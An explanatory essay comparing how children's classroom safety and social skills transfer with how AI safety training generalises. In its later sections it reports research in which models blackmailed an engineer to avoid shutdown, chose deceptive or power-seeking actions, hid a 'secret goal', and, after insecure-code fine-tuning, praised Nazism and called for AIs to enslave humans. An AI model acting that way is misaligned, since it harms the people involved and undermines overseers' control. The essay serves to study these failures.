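# Whether classroom skills and AI safety training carry over to new situations

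## What transfer means for a pupil and for a language model

Transfer means applying what was learned in one situation to a different one. Psychologists have argued about it for more than a century because most teaching depends on it. Teachers have children for a few hours a day and hope that what they practise in school will be useful elsewhere. The developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now depend on transfer too. They train a model to behave safely on a limited set of examples, then release it to people who will use it in ways the examples didn't cover.

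Suppose a seven-year-old has had a lesson on gun safety and, when the teacher asks, can repeat the rule word for word: don't touch it, leave the room, tell an adult. A month later, the child and a friend find a pistol in a drawer at the friend's house, with no adult in sight. Reciting the rule in class is weak evidence of what the child will do now, so some researchers have staged this situation with disabled guns and secretly watched how children respond.

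A user in a chat window asks a language model for help blackmailing a colleague, and the model declines. A tester then gives the same model a goal, a company mailbox, and tools for reading and sending messages. The mailbox contains messages revealing that an engineer is about to shut the model down, along with evidence that the engineer is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that in fictional scenarios of this kind, models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail though nobody had asked for it.

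*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides the process into three steps. A learner has to recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it accurately and apply it to the new case. The teacher's question shows the child which knowledge is relevant, so the child only has to recall it. The drawer comes with no question, so the child must also recognise what is relevant. Similarly, the chat request includes the word "blackmail", while the mailbox contains only facts, a goal and a "send" button. This comparison is about what each test requires of the learner, not what happens inside a model.

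### How far the new situation is from the lesson

Transfer is near when the new situation is much like the one where the skill was learned, and far when it is very different. A pupil who learns to calm down before a maths test and does the same before a spelling test shows near transfer. If the same person calms down during a quarrel with a landlord at nineteen, that is far transfer.

The transfer is far in several respects, because the subject, the place, the people present and the year have all changed. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that the long dispute over whether far transfer happens at all had made little progress because researchers were comparing different kinds of transfer. They proposed nine dimensions for classifying each study. Three describe the content of the transfer: how specific or general the learned skill is, what change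 in performance counts as success, and how much the learner has to remember without a prompt. The other six describe the context, and both examples can be classified on them, though the model's fits less easily.

| Dimension | The child and the gun | The model and the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Gun safety both times | Blackmail both times, the second time in the midst of company business |
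| Place | From a classroom to a friend's house | From a chat window to a software environment with tools |
| Time | From the day of the lesson to a month later | No real counterpart while the model stays unchanged |
| Purpose | From pleasing a teacher to satisfying curiosity | From answering a user to completing an assigned job |
| Social setting | From a class with an adult to one friend | From a conversation with one person to working alone on other people's messages |
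| Form of the task | From saying the rule to walking away | From writing a reply to taking an action |

In both examples the subject matter stays nearly the same while almost everything around it changes, so someone who looked only at the subject would call both transfers near. For this reason Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to look for one overall figure for far transfer. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but no tests of conditions that matter for many of the main questions. The taxonomy also lacks a common unit. It can show that a study changed the place and kept the purpose, but not whether that is farther transfer than changing the purpose and keeping the place.

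A child has a body, feelings and friends, learns from a handful of lessons, and grows up between the lesson and the test. A language model has been trained on more text than any person could read, and its developers can copy it and run the same scenario on it a thousand times, starting fresh each time. Given these differences, similar findings about the two are not evidence that they learn in the same way.

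### What schools teach and how researchers test it

Schools use social and emotional learning (SEL) to teach skills such as recognising emotions, self-control, getting on with others and making decisions. In *Socio-emotional learning*, Rimm-Kaufman (2026) describes the five competencies set out by CASEL, the main American hub for SEL research and policy. Self-awareness includes knowing one's emotions and how they affect one's behaviour. Self-management includes handling stress and strong feelings. Social awareness means seeing another person's point of view. Relationship skills include resisting bad social pressure and asking for help. Responsible decision-making means thinking through how an action will affect oneself and others. Schools give universal programmes to every pupil and targeted programmes, often one to one, to pupils who need more help. Americans spent $765 million on SEL programmes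 between November 2019 and April 2021.

Life-skills programmes are courses that teach skills for everyday risks and choices, such as refusing drugs, negotiating or staying safe. *Life and social skills*, a page from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), quotes the World Health Organization's definition of life skills as abilities that let people "deal effectively with the demands and challenges of everyday life". UNICEF's definition adds that a course has to balance knowledge, attitudes and skills, because risky behaviour is unlikely to change if the course neglects any of them. Both definitions imply transfer, because people meet the demands of everyday life outside lessons.

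The two kinds of course overlap. Second Step, an American programme for pupils of about 11 and 12, has weekly lessons on empathy, bullying, handling emotion, problem-solving and avoiding drugs, each followed by a take-home task, according to *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, a review of anti-bullying research. PATHS (Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies) is much larger. According to *The effectiveness of Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies program*, it has about 40 lessons in each school year from pre-kindergarten to sixth grade, and teachers should encourage pupils to use the skills in other subjects, in games and with their parents.

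*Using core components in process evaluation* (Alemdar, Qualter and colleagues, 2026) describes Passport, a programme for children aged 9 to 11 taught in sessions of 55 to 60 minutes. The class reads a comic strip in which the characters have a problem, and the teacher asks guided questions about it and leads a discussion. Pupils then play a game in which they draw situation cards and act out ways of coping. Under two "Golden Rules", a way of coping should improve the situation or bring emotional relief, and it must not hurt anyone. An activity to do at home with the family extends the lesson beyond school.

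Alemdar and colleagues observed 12 lessons in four English primary schools and saw mostly teacher talk, whole-class discussion and short written tasks. Teachers often shortened or skipped the planned role play and card game. The sample is small, but these cuts matter for transfer because acting out a quarrel is the part of the lesson most like having one. Classes also miss whole lessons. Humphrey, Barlow and Lendrum (2017), in *Quality Matters*, sent observers to 69 English classrooms using PATHS and found that classes were on course to complete, on average, about 65% of the year's lessons.

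Researchers usually test whether a programme works by running a school-randomised trial. *Examining the impact of a universal social and emotional learning intervention (Passport)* (O’Brien, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023) sets out the advance plan for a typical example, the English trial of Passport. The team would recruit 60 primary schools with 2,400 pupils, have the pupils fill in questionnaires, and then randomly assign each school to teach Passport for 18 weeks or keep its usual curriculum. Pupils would answer again after the course and once more a year later. The researchers expected most of the comparison schools to spend time on social and emotional skills already, so the trial would measure what Passport added to ordinary English practice, a harder test than a comparison with schools that teach no such skills.

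Chance allocates whole schools because teachers give lessons to whole classes, and because pupils in the same school talk to each other, so that the lesson would leak to the untaught. The price is a larger trial. Pupils at one school tend to resemble each other, and each extra pupil from that school adds less information than a stranger would. Parker, Nunns and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*, give the standard correction, the design effect:

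DE = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of pupils measured in each school, and ρ is the share of the outcome's total variation that lies between schools rather than within them. In data from five British trials, most values of ρ for outcomes that pupils reported themselves were below 0.04. With 40 pupils in each school, a value of 0.04 gives a design effect of 1 + 39 × 0.04, or 2.56. The 2,400 pupils in the Passport plan would then provide about as much information as 940 pupils allocated individually.

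Researchers report trial results as an effect size, which is the difference between the taught and untaught groups in standard deviations. O'Brien and colleagues cite pooled estimates that universal SEL programmes reduce symptoms such as anxiety and low mood by 0.19 to 0.24 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means that the average taught pupil has fewer symptoms than about 58% of untaught pupils. Alemdar and colleagues report that Passport had no statistically significant effect on any main or secondary outcome in the English trial.

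The effect sizes in these trials come from forms that pupils, parents or teachers fill in, so they share the limits of those reports. Teachers can rate only what they see, which is mostly behaviour at school. Parents are better placed to notice a change at home, but they too miss what happens when no adult is around. Pupils can report on more situations, but their answers record what they believe or are willing to admit.

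### How developers train a model to behave safely

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to behave safely after pretraining, by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from general text. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, including a villain's speech as fluently as a nurse's. Nothing in pretraining selects the kind of speaker the developer wants.

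In supervised training, the developer assembles transcripts in which an assistant responds well, sometimes to dangerous requests, and trains the model to reproduce the assistant's side. The model is still trained to predict text, but on far fewer and more carefully chosen texts than in pretraining.

It is often easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a perfect one, and preference training makes use of this. People or other models compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the preference model, to score any response. In reinforcement learning, the model under training then writes its own responses, rather than being given examples to imitate as in supervised training. The preference model or another grader scores these responses, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

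Document training is a more recent addition and comes before the model trains on conversations. The developer trains the model on documents or stories, often synthetic, about how an AI behaves. Anthropic's material includes fiction about AIs that act well and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may recite the constitution perfectly without acting on it, a risk teachers would recognise. They therefore tested factual recall and behaviour separately.

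Each of these stages draws on some range of situations, called the training distribution. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the safety examples were conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. A new harmful question in a chat window falls inside that distribution, even if its wording has never occurred before. An out-of-distribution test uses situations that differ in kind from the training examples. The mailbox is such a situation because it is an agentic setting, where a model uses tools and takes actions over several steps.

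Whether a test is out of distribution depends on the model's training as much as on the test. Anthropic later trained two models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on synthetic dilemmas built much like the blackmail scenario. A good score on that scenario is evidence of near transfer at most for these models, but it would be evidence of farther transfer for a model trained only on conversations. Pretraining can also make it unclear whether a test is out of distribution, because a model may have read about a published test. Kutasov and colleagues guarded against this by experimenting on models whose pretraining had ended before the blackmail scenario became public.

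The blackmail scenario is also a honeypot test, a staged scenario that offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Researchers usually report a misalignment rate, which is the share of test runs in which the model takes the harmful or forbidden action. If a model attempts blackmail in 20 of 100 runs, the rate is 20%. This rate describes a single model's behaviour, so it cannot be converted into an effect size, which measures the difference between two groups of learners relative to the variation within them. A rate of zero applies only to the scenarios tested. The Anthropic team tried three (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) and states that it cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others.

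### Transfer, reach and duration

Researchers in both fields use "transfer" and "generalisation" for questions that need different evidence. The comparison between pupils and models is mainly about whether the same learner uses a skill in a new situation, which is transfer as defined above. The child at the drawer and the model at the mailbox are both examples of this.

A programme has reach if it works for other learners. Passport came from Quebec, and a small Canadian trial by its developers had given promising results before the English team tested it on children in another country. O'Brien and colleagues write about the "cultural transferability" of programmes, but even if questionnaires filled in at school showed that a programme succeeded in every country that tried it, they would not show that any child used the skill at home. In AI, the equivalent question is whether a training method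 that works on one model also works on others. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two classes of Claude model and warn that other developers' models may respond differently.

How long an effect lasts is also separate from whether it transfers. The English trial planned to repeat its measures a year after the course, which would show whether an effect had lasted but not whether it had spread beyond what the questionnaires cover. Time alone doesn't change a model's parameters, but further training can weaken or erase what the model has learned. The Anthropic team used honeypot tests to check whether gains from document training survived later reinforcement learning, so it examined duration and transfer together.

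The two are hard to separate in practice because pupils seldom need a skill on the day they learn it. Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, point out that an easy way of studying sometimes produces better scores on an immediate test but loses that advantage after a delay, and that learners who do well straight away tend to overestimate how much they will remember. A test on the last day of a course can mislead a school in the same way, because a pupil who passes it may forget the rule within a month and be unable to apply it when it is needed.

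## What theories of human learning say makes a skill carry over

Psychologists have offered three influential accounts of what would help that pupil use the rule when it is needed. According to the oldest, from 1901, practice at one task improves performance on another only where the two tasks share parts. Eighty years later, researchers on problem-solving argued that people carry a solution over to a new problem when they have understood its underlying structure. Behaviour analysts, who train behaviour mainly through cues and rewards, focused more on producing transfer than on explaining it, and in the 1970s they listed ways to do so.

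### Identical elements

Around 1900 many educators defended Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind. They thought hard study strengthened general powers such as attention and memory, which pupils could then use on anything. The idea survives in commercial brain training, and meta-analyses have since tested it. In 1901 the American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested a modest version of the educators' belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. If practice strengthens a general power, it should at least help with a second task that most people would call the same as the first.

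Their subjects each guessed the areas of about 125 pieces of paper, with drawings of three squares of known size for reference. The pieces included 13 rectangles of nearly identical proportions and 27 triangles, circles and irregular figures in the same range of sizes. Each subject then trained on rectangles alone, checking the true area and noting the error after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, the subject took the first test again.

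By the end of training, the six subjects' average errors on the rectangles ranged from 0.4 to 4 square centimetres. On the other shapes their average errors were still between 5 and 21 square centimetres, and two of the six had become worse than they were before training. Five of the six did better, relative to where they had started, on test rectangles than on the other shapes. The sample was tiny. The experiment also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice, in which case the real transfer was even smaller.

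Even judging the area of rectangles was less of a single skill than it sounds. One subject's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for a rectangle of 41 square centimetres and half that for one of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that chance could not plausibly explain such jumps in four of the six sets of guesses they examined. They described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations" and concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two contain identical elements.

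An element in this sense can be a thought. Someone who remembers what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use that memory to judge both rectangles and triangles. One subject learned in training to correct for a constant error and did so with every shape. That person's average error on the untrained shapes fell from 28 to 5.2, the largest drop among the six subjects. In a second paper with the same title, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) described a woman who began with almost no idea how big a square centimetre was. Her average error on four small shapes was 22.7. It fell to 8.8 after she looked at areas of known size for two minutes, and 28 rounds of training on rectangles then reduced it only to 6.0.

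Other results in the second paper were less encouraging. A man practised judging the length of lines of up to an inch and a half until his total error fell to 22% of its starting level. Over the same period, his total error on 28 lines of 6 to 12 inches rose from 7.5 inches to 11.

On this account, a lesson about refusing a cigarette will help at a party to the extent that the two share features, such as a friend's coaxing, the embarrassment of saying no, or a particular sentence to say. A role play can include all of these, while a worksheet can include very few.

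### The structure of a solution

People sometimes carry an idea between situations that look nothing alike, as when a physics student thinks of electric current as water in a pipe. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker to study how this happens. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, while a weaker ray would harm neither. The solver has to work out how the doctor can use the rays to save the patient.

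One good answer, which hardly anyone thinks of without help, is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Each ray passes harmlessly through healthy tissue, but their effects add up where they meet.

Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, and each has mines that a large force would set off but a small group would not. The general divides his army, sends a small group down each road, and has all the groups reach the fortress at the same time.

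To use the story, a student has to match its parts to those of the puzzle. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the small groups to weak rays, so dividing the army suggests dividing the rays. Some details don't match. The mines threaten the general's own army, whereas the rays threaten the patient's tissue, and the puzzle never mentions that there are many routes to the tumour. But in both cases, a force that cannot travel whole by one route can be split up and brought together at the target. Psychologists call such a shared pattern a schema, an outline of a kind of problem and its solution without the particulars.

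In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) later used the same puzzle to test what happens when students read two stories. The table shows the main results of both studies.

| What students did before the puzzle | Hint to use the stories | Share who gave the converging-rays answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read no story | No | 0% of 10 in one experiment, 8% of 50 in another | Gick and Holyoak |
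| Memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones | No | 20% of 15 | Gick and Holyoak |
| Memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones | Yes | 92% of 12 | Gick and Holyoak |
| Memorised the fortress story only | No | 41% of 17 | Gick and Holyoak |
| Read and summarised two matching stories | No | 16% of 19 | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Also wrote down how the two stories were alike | No | 47% of 19 | Catrambone and Holyoak |
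| Compared two stories, then spent 30 minutes on another task | No | 11% of 35 | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Compared two stories, then came back a week later to a different room | No | 7% of 15 | Catrambone and Holyoak |

The hint said only that one of the stories might help, yet it made a large difference. Students with and without the hint had recalled the fortress story about equally well, at about 32 and 34 of its 43 pieces of information, so memory does not explain the difference. Students could apply the story once prompted, but without the hint most did not notice that it was relevant. The child at the drawer must also notice, without help, that earlier learning is relevant. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students with a hint did significantly better than those without one.

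Comparing two stories partly replaced the hint. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a ring of firefighters throw their buckets of water at once. It has no soldiers or mines, so a student who writes down what it has in common with the fortress story ends up with something close to the schema. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, had already found that people often arrived at a schema this way, and that the quality of the schema strongly predicted who would solve the puzzle. The 1989 results are weaker evidence for the same pattern. Of the students whose comparison mentioned at least one part of the solution, 58% solved the puzzle without a hint, against 29% of the others, but with 19 students that gap could be chance. The table's figures for one story (41%) and two uncompared stories (16%) come from different experiments, so they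 don't show that one story works better, and the fair comparison is between the two groups of 19.

The gain also disappeared after students spent half an hour filling in a questionnaire for a different study, although 71% of them solved the puzzle either unprompted or after a hint. Needham and Begg (1991) mention an earlier experiment by Spencer and Weisberg in which two stories produced no transfer when a new experimenter handed out the puzzle, printed in a different ink and typeface. That change is trivial on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions of distance. Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got unprompted transfer after a week and a change of setting. They used three stories, asked detailed questions that directed students to the parts that mattered, and slightly reworded the puzzle to bring out a feature it shared with the stories.

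People apply an earlier solution more readily when the new problem resembles the old one on the surface. Holyoak and Koh (1987) showed this in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* with 21 students who had met the tumour puzzle in their psychology textbook. Three to seven days later, the students had to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb with a laser, when a beam strong enough to do it would break the glass. Without any hint, 81% suggested using several weak beams, compared with only one of ten students whose textbook lacked the puzzle. A laser is far more like an X-ray than an army is, and Holyoak and Koh argue that such surface features help people recall the earlier case, while its structure matters more for using it once recalled. This supports a good deal of Thorndike and Woodworth's view, because people often need an ordinary resemblance to think of what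 they know, even if they may also need to grasp its structure to use it.

### Planning for generalisation

In *An Implicit Technology of Generalization* (1977), Stokes and Baer reviewed some 270 studies from applied behaviour analysis, a field that changes behaviour by changing what comes before and after it. They considered a behaviour generalised when it appeared with other people, in other places or at later times, without anyone having to recreate the training there. The most common approach they found was what they named "train and hope", which meant teaching the behaviour and then checking whether it appeared elsewhere. Stokes and Baer wanted trainers to plan for generalisation as carefully as they planned the first lesson, and sorted the methods they found into a list.

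One method is to train with enough different examples. In a 1974 study by Stokes, Baer and Jackson, four children living in an institution learned to greet a trainer by waving. With one trainer, the greeting usually did not spread to other adults. After a second trainer joined in, the children also greeted staff who had taken no part in the teaching. A related method, loose teaching, varies everything about the lesson that doesn't matter. A teacher showing a child how to ask to join a game might practise in both the corridor and the classroom, change her tone of voice, and accept either "Can I play?" or "Do you need another person?" This makes the child less likely to tie the skill to one room or one form of words.

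Trainers can also put the same cues into both settings. If a boy is learning to take turns so that he can play football at break, the lesson might use the playground ball and include two of the boys he plays with. Here the trainer applies the theory of identical elements by adding shared elements on purpose.

Teachers also need to plan when and where they give rewards. If a teacher praises every act of sharing in the lesson and none at lunch, pupils learn exactly where sharing gets praised. If the praise comes only now and then, at times and in places pupils cannot predict, they have no way to tell that it has stopped, so they are more likely to go on sharing when the teacher isn't there.

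The method closest to ordinary classroom teaching gives the learner something to take into new situations, usually words. A girl who loses her temper might learn to tell herself "stop, breathe, then talk". She can say this anywhere, so it can act as a common cue in places the teacher has never seen. Stokes and Baer, though, treat saying a rule and following it as separate behaviours. If a trainer rewards only saying the rule, the learner may not learn to follow it, as with the child who can recite the gun rule.

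Two more entries on the list concern the place where the learner needs the skill. If a behaviour fails to appear there, the trainer can train it there as well. The trainer can also choose skills that other people will reward without being asked. A shy child who learns to start conversations will generally get conversations in return, and these can keep the habit going after the lessons end. Refusing a drink at a party may bring ridicule instead, so there is less reason to expect that skill to last.

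Much of the research behind the list involved a few learners at a time, with close supervision and immediate rewards. Some of the methods, such as varying the examples, are far easier than others for a teacher with thirty pupils and one lesson a week to use.

### Whether a teacher can teach the principle itself

The theories disagree most clearly about whether a school short of time can state a general principle once and let pupils work out the cases for themselves. Thorndike and Woodworth saw no sign that training improved anything as general as "attention" or "accuracy", but a definite idea could carry over. For example, a woman who learned what a square centimetre looked like could use that idea on any shape.

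Charles Judd gave principles a larger role. In his 1908 experiment, schoolboys threw darts at a target under water. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* presents the experiment as an early challenge to Thorndike's theory of identical elements. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target was not where it seemed to be. Judd explained this to half the boys, which made no significant difference at first. When he changed the depth of the water, the boys who knew the principle adapted better. But by then they had practice as well as the explanation, so the result doesn't show that an explanation is enough by itself. Thorndike could also have replied that the idea of refraction was an element common to both depths.

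Later experiments tested how stating a principle and giving examples each affect transfer. In Gick and Holyoak's 1983 study, adding a statement or diagram of the principle helped little when people had read one story, but helped a lot when they had read two. *Constraints on Accessing Abstract Source Information* (Chen, Yanowitz and Daehler, 1995) reports much the same for children, who often gained nothing from an abstract principle alone but transferred it better when they also had concrete examples. Catrambone and Holyoak cite earlier work in statistics and algebra in which students taught abstract rules together with examples later used the rules unprompted. On the schema account, then, a teacher can teach a principle directly if the learner also has examples of it. Stokes and Baer's approach also requires that acting on the principle bring the learner some reward, which the puzzle experiments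 never tested.

The theory of identical elements is harder to refute. Transfer between two tasks with nothing in common would refute it, but once thoughts and habits count as elements, a defender can nearly always find a shared one after transfer has been observed. The theory becomes testable if researchers list the shared elements beforehand and predict less transfer between tasks that share fewer of them. Thorndike and Woodworth's results mostly followed this pattern, but their subjects' improvement on the largest shapes, which were the least like the training rectangles in size, did not fit the trend. They did not think this exception was due to chance.

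The schema account predicts that people who can describe the structure of a problem are more likely to solve a new one. But when Catrambone and Holyoak tested students after a delay and a change of task, even those who had written a good description did no better without a hint than people who had read no story. With the hint, 78% of them solved the puzzle, against 48% of those whose descriptions were poor. A schema seems to help people apply what they know once they are reminded of it, but not to ensure that they think of it unprompted.

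Stokes and Baer offered a set of techniques more than a theory, so a single result could hardly overturn it. Researchers can test each technique by teaching the same skill with and without it. The general approach would look unnecessary if "train and hope", teaching a skill without planning for it to carry over, usually worked. It would look mistaken if skills regularly lasted for years in places where using them had only bad consequences.

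### Six conditions to test

Together, the three accounts predict that a skill is more likely to carry over under six conditions. Most of the evidence for these predictions so far comes from experiments with paper shapes and student puzzles, and from small training studies.

The theory of identical elements directly implies that practice should resemble the situation where the skill will be used, as does Stokes and Baer's advice to put common cues in both settings. The schema account supports this for a narrower reason, which is that resemblance helps people notice when an earlier lesson applies. A course in which people rehearse realistic quarrels should therefore do more to improve how they behave in real ones than a course in which they discuss quarrels.

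According to schema theory, varied examples help because comparing different cases helps learners drop the particulars. Stokes and Baer saw variety as a way to stop learners from tying a skill to one person or place. Thorndike and Woodworth would expect variety to help only by covering more of the elements that later situations contain. Because lessons are short, teachers must balance variety against similarity to later situations. They can spend an hour making one scene lifelike or sketching six different ones, and the theories do not establish which is the better use of the time.

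The schema account, more than the other theories, predicts that teaching the reason for a rule helps, provided that examples come with it. It predicts that pupils who learn the reason will do better in cases the rule doesn't mention than pupils who had the same practice without it. The identical elements theory allows for a benefit only if the reason comes to mind both in the original setting and in the new one.

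Stokes and Baer advise training a behaviour wherever it fails to appear, which is the basis for practising with feedback in the real setting. By their definition, success there is not generalisation, because the behaviour was trained in that setting. Such practice reduces how far the skill has to carry over. Thorndike and Woodworth's figures also give a reason to do some practice without feedback, since five of their six subjects made larger errors on the familiar rectangles when they could no longer look up the answer after each guess.

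Of the three accounts, mainly Stokes and Baer's considers whether the learner's surroundings support the behaviour. The other two deal with what the learner brings to a new situation and cover little of what happens after the first attempt. If Stokes and Baer are right, a pupil who returns to friends who welcome a new skill should use it more over time than one who learned it equally well but returns to friends who mock it.

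The last condition, enough training for the skill to last, follows least directly from the theories. Thorndike and Woodworth thought people learn by gradually forming many particular associations, which takes repetition. In Catrambone and Holyoak's experiments, people given two stories and a simple comparison could not use what they had learned a week later without a hint, but people given the fuller treatment could. Stokes and Baer counted persistence over time as a form of generalisation and recommended unpredictable rewards to achieve it. None of them specified how much training is enough, so anyone can explain a course's failure by saying it was too short. A fair test has to compare a shorter course with a longer one and follow both groups well after the lessons end.

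## What theory says about how safety training spreads in a model

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible reasons why Claude 4 sometimes used blackmail in the mailbox scenario. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the training meant to make the model more capable might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might never have covered how the model should behave when working alone with tools. They concluded that this gap in the safety training was largely responsible, partly because changing the text about AIs in the model's training data reduced the blackmail.

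A gap in safety training explains why the training didn't prevent blackmail, but not why the model chose blackmail when it could have just answered the emails. Nor does it explain why training sometimes changes behaviour in situations it never covered. The theories that address these questions are new, but researchers can test them by controlling everything a model reads in training, which psychologists can't do with people.

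### What fills a gap in safety training

Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that where safety training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI. Pretraining text includes science fiction. A mailbox containing a shutdown notice and evidence of an affair resembles the opening of a thriller, and computers in thrillers usually resist being switched off, so the model may resist too.

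Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. On their account, because the Assistant is an AI, the model draws on the AIs in its training text, and some of the best known, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are killers. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that any later training rewarded such a goal, but it is a common example in writing about AI takeover.

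In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading about AIs has this effect. They pretrained four small models (6.9 billion parameters each) on about 550 billion tokens of text that differed mainly in what it contained about AI. They then tested each model on thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was wrong but gave the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown.

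| Text used in pretraining | Wrong choices on topics the added documents covered | Wrong choices on topics they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test of transfer, and adding good examples helped there as much as on the topics the examples covered. It also helped far more than removing bad examples. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the documents show an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on almost no text about AIs has no examples of that choice.

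All four models then received the same training on conversations and preferences. The safety examples in this training dealt mostly with toxic content and requests for dangerous information, while the test scenarios involved deception and power-seeking, which is the kind of gap the hypothesis describes. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the wrong action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs.

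One result fits the hypothesis poorly. After the further training, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the model with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. If so, a model doesn't simply imitate the AIs described in its training data. The study also trained only one model of each kind and tested them only on choices between two written options. It didn't vary how much the safety training covered, so it can't show that wider gaps in coverage do more harm.

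### How one habit could change a whole character

The persona selection model also predicts that training will spread beyond the situations it covers, because each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who secretly adds a security hole to a customer's program without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious. Training a model to do this should therefore make its Assistant more malicious in general.

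Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows the reasoning:

new odds of malice = old odds × (chance that a malicious programmer does this ÷ chance that an honest one does)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that a programmer is malicious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in 80% of jobs while an honest but careless one does so in 20%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds by 4, so after five the odds are 1,024 to 99, or about 10 to 1 in favour of malice. If the customer had asked for flawed code to use in a class on computer security, both programmers would have supplied it and the odds would not have changed. For the theory to hold, training only has to push a model in the same direction as this calculation, not match it exactly.

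*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an effect that fits this prediction, called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

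The team then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. Some of the harmful answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

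Three comparisons help narrow down the cause of the broad misalignment. Models trained in the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests also did not become broadly misaligned, which suggests that weaker refusals were not the cause. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but in response to users who had asked for it, for example for teaching. These models gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from the request, which changed what the code implied about the character who wrote it.

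Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team had picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They found the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two open models with 235 and 397 billion parameters, which is consistent with it occurring mainly in large models.

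The broad misbehaviour also came late in training. At the last saved point before it appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein's models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early prevented the misbehaviour while keeping at least 90% of the skill, although Betley and colleagues had doubted that it would help. A model can therefore learn most of the coding task without developing the broad misbehaviour.

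Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the character inside the model in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that seem to correspond to a concept. In four open models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of responses, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought their behaviour almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. If that is right, the bad character comes from the same general text that fills gaps in safety training. Marks and colleagues caution that current tools may be better at finding features left over from pretraining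 than new ones, which would make the theory look stronger than it is.

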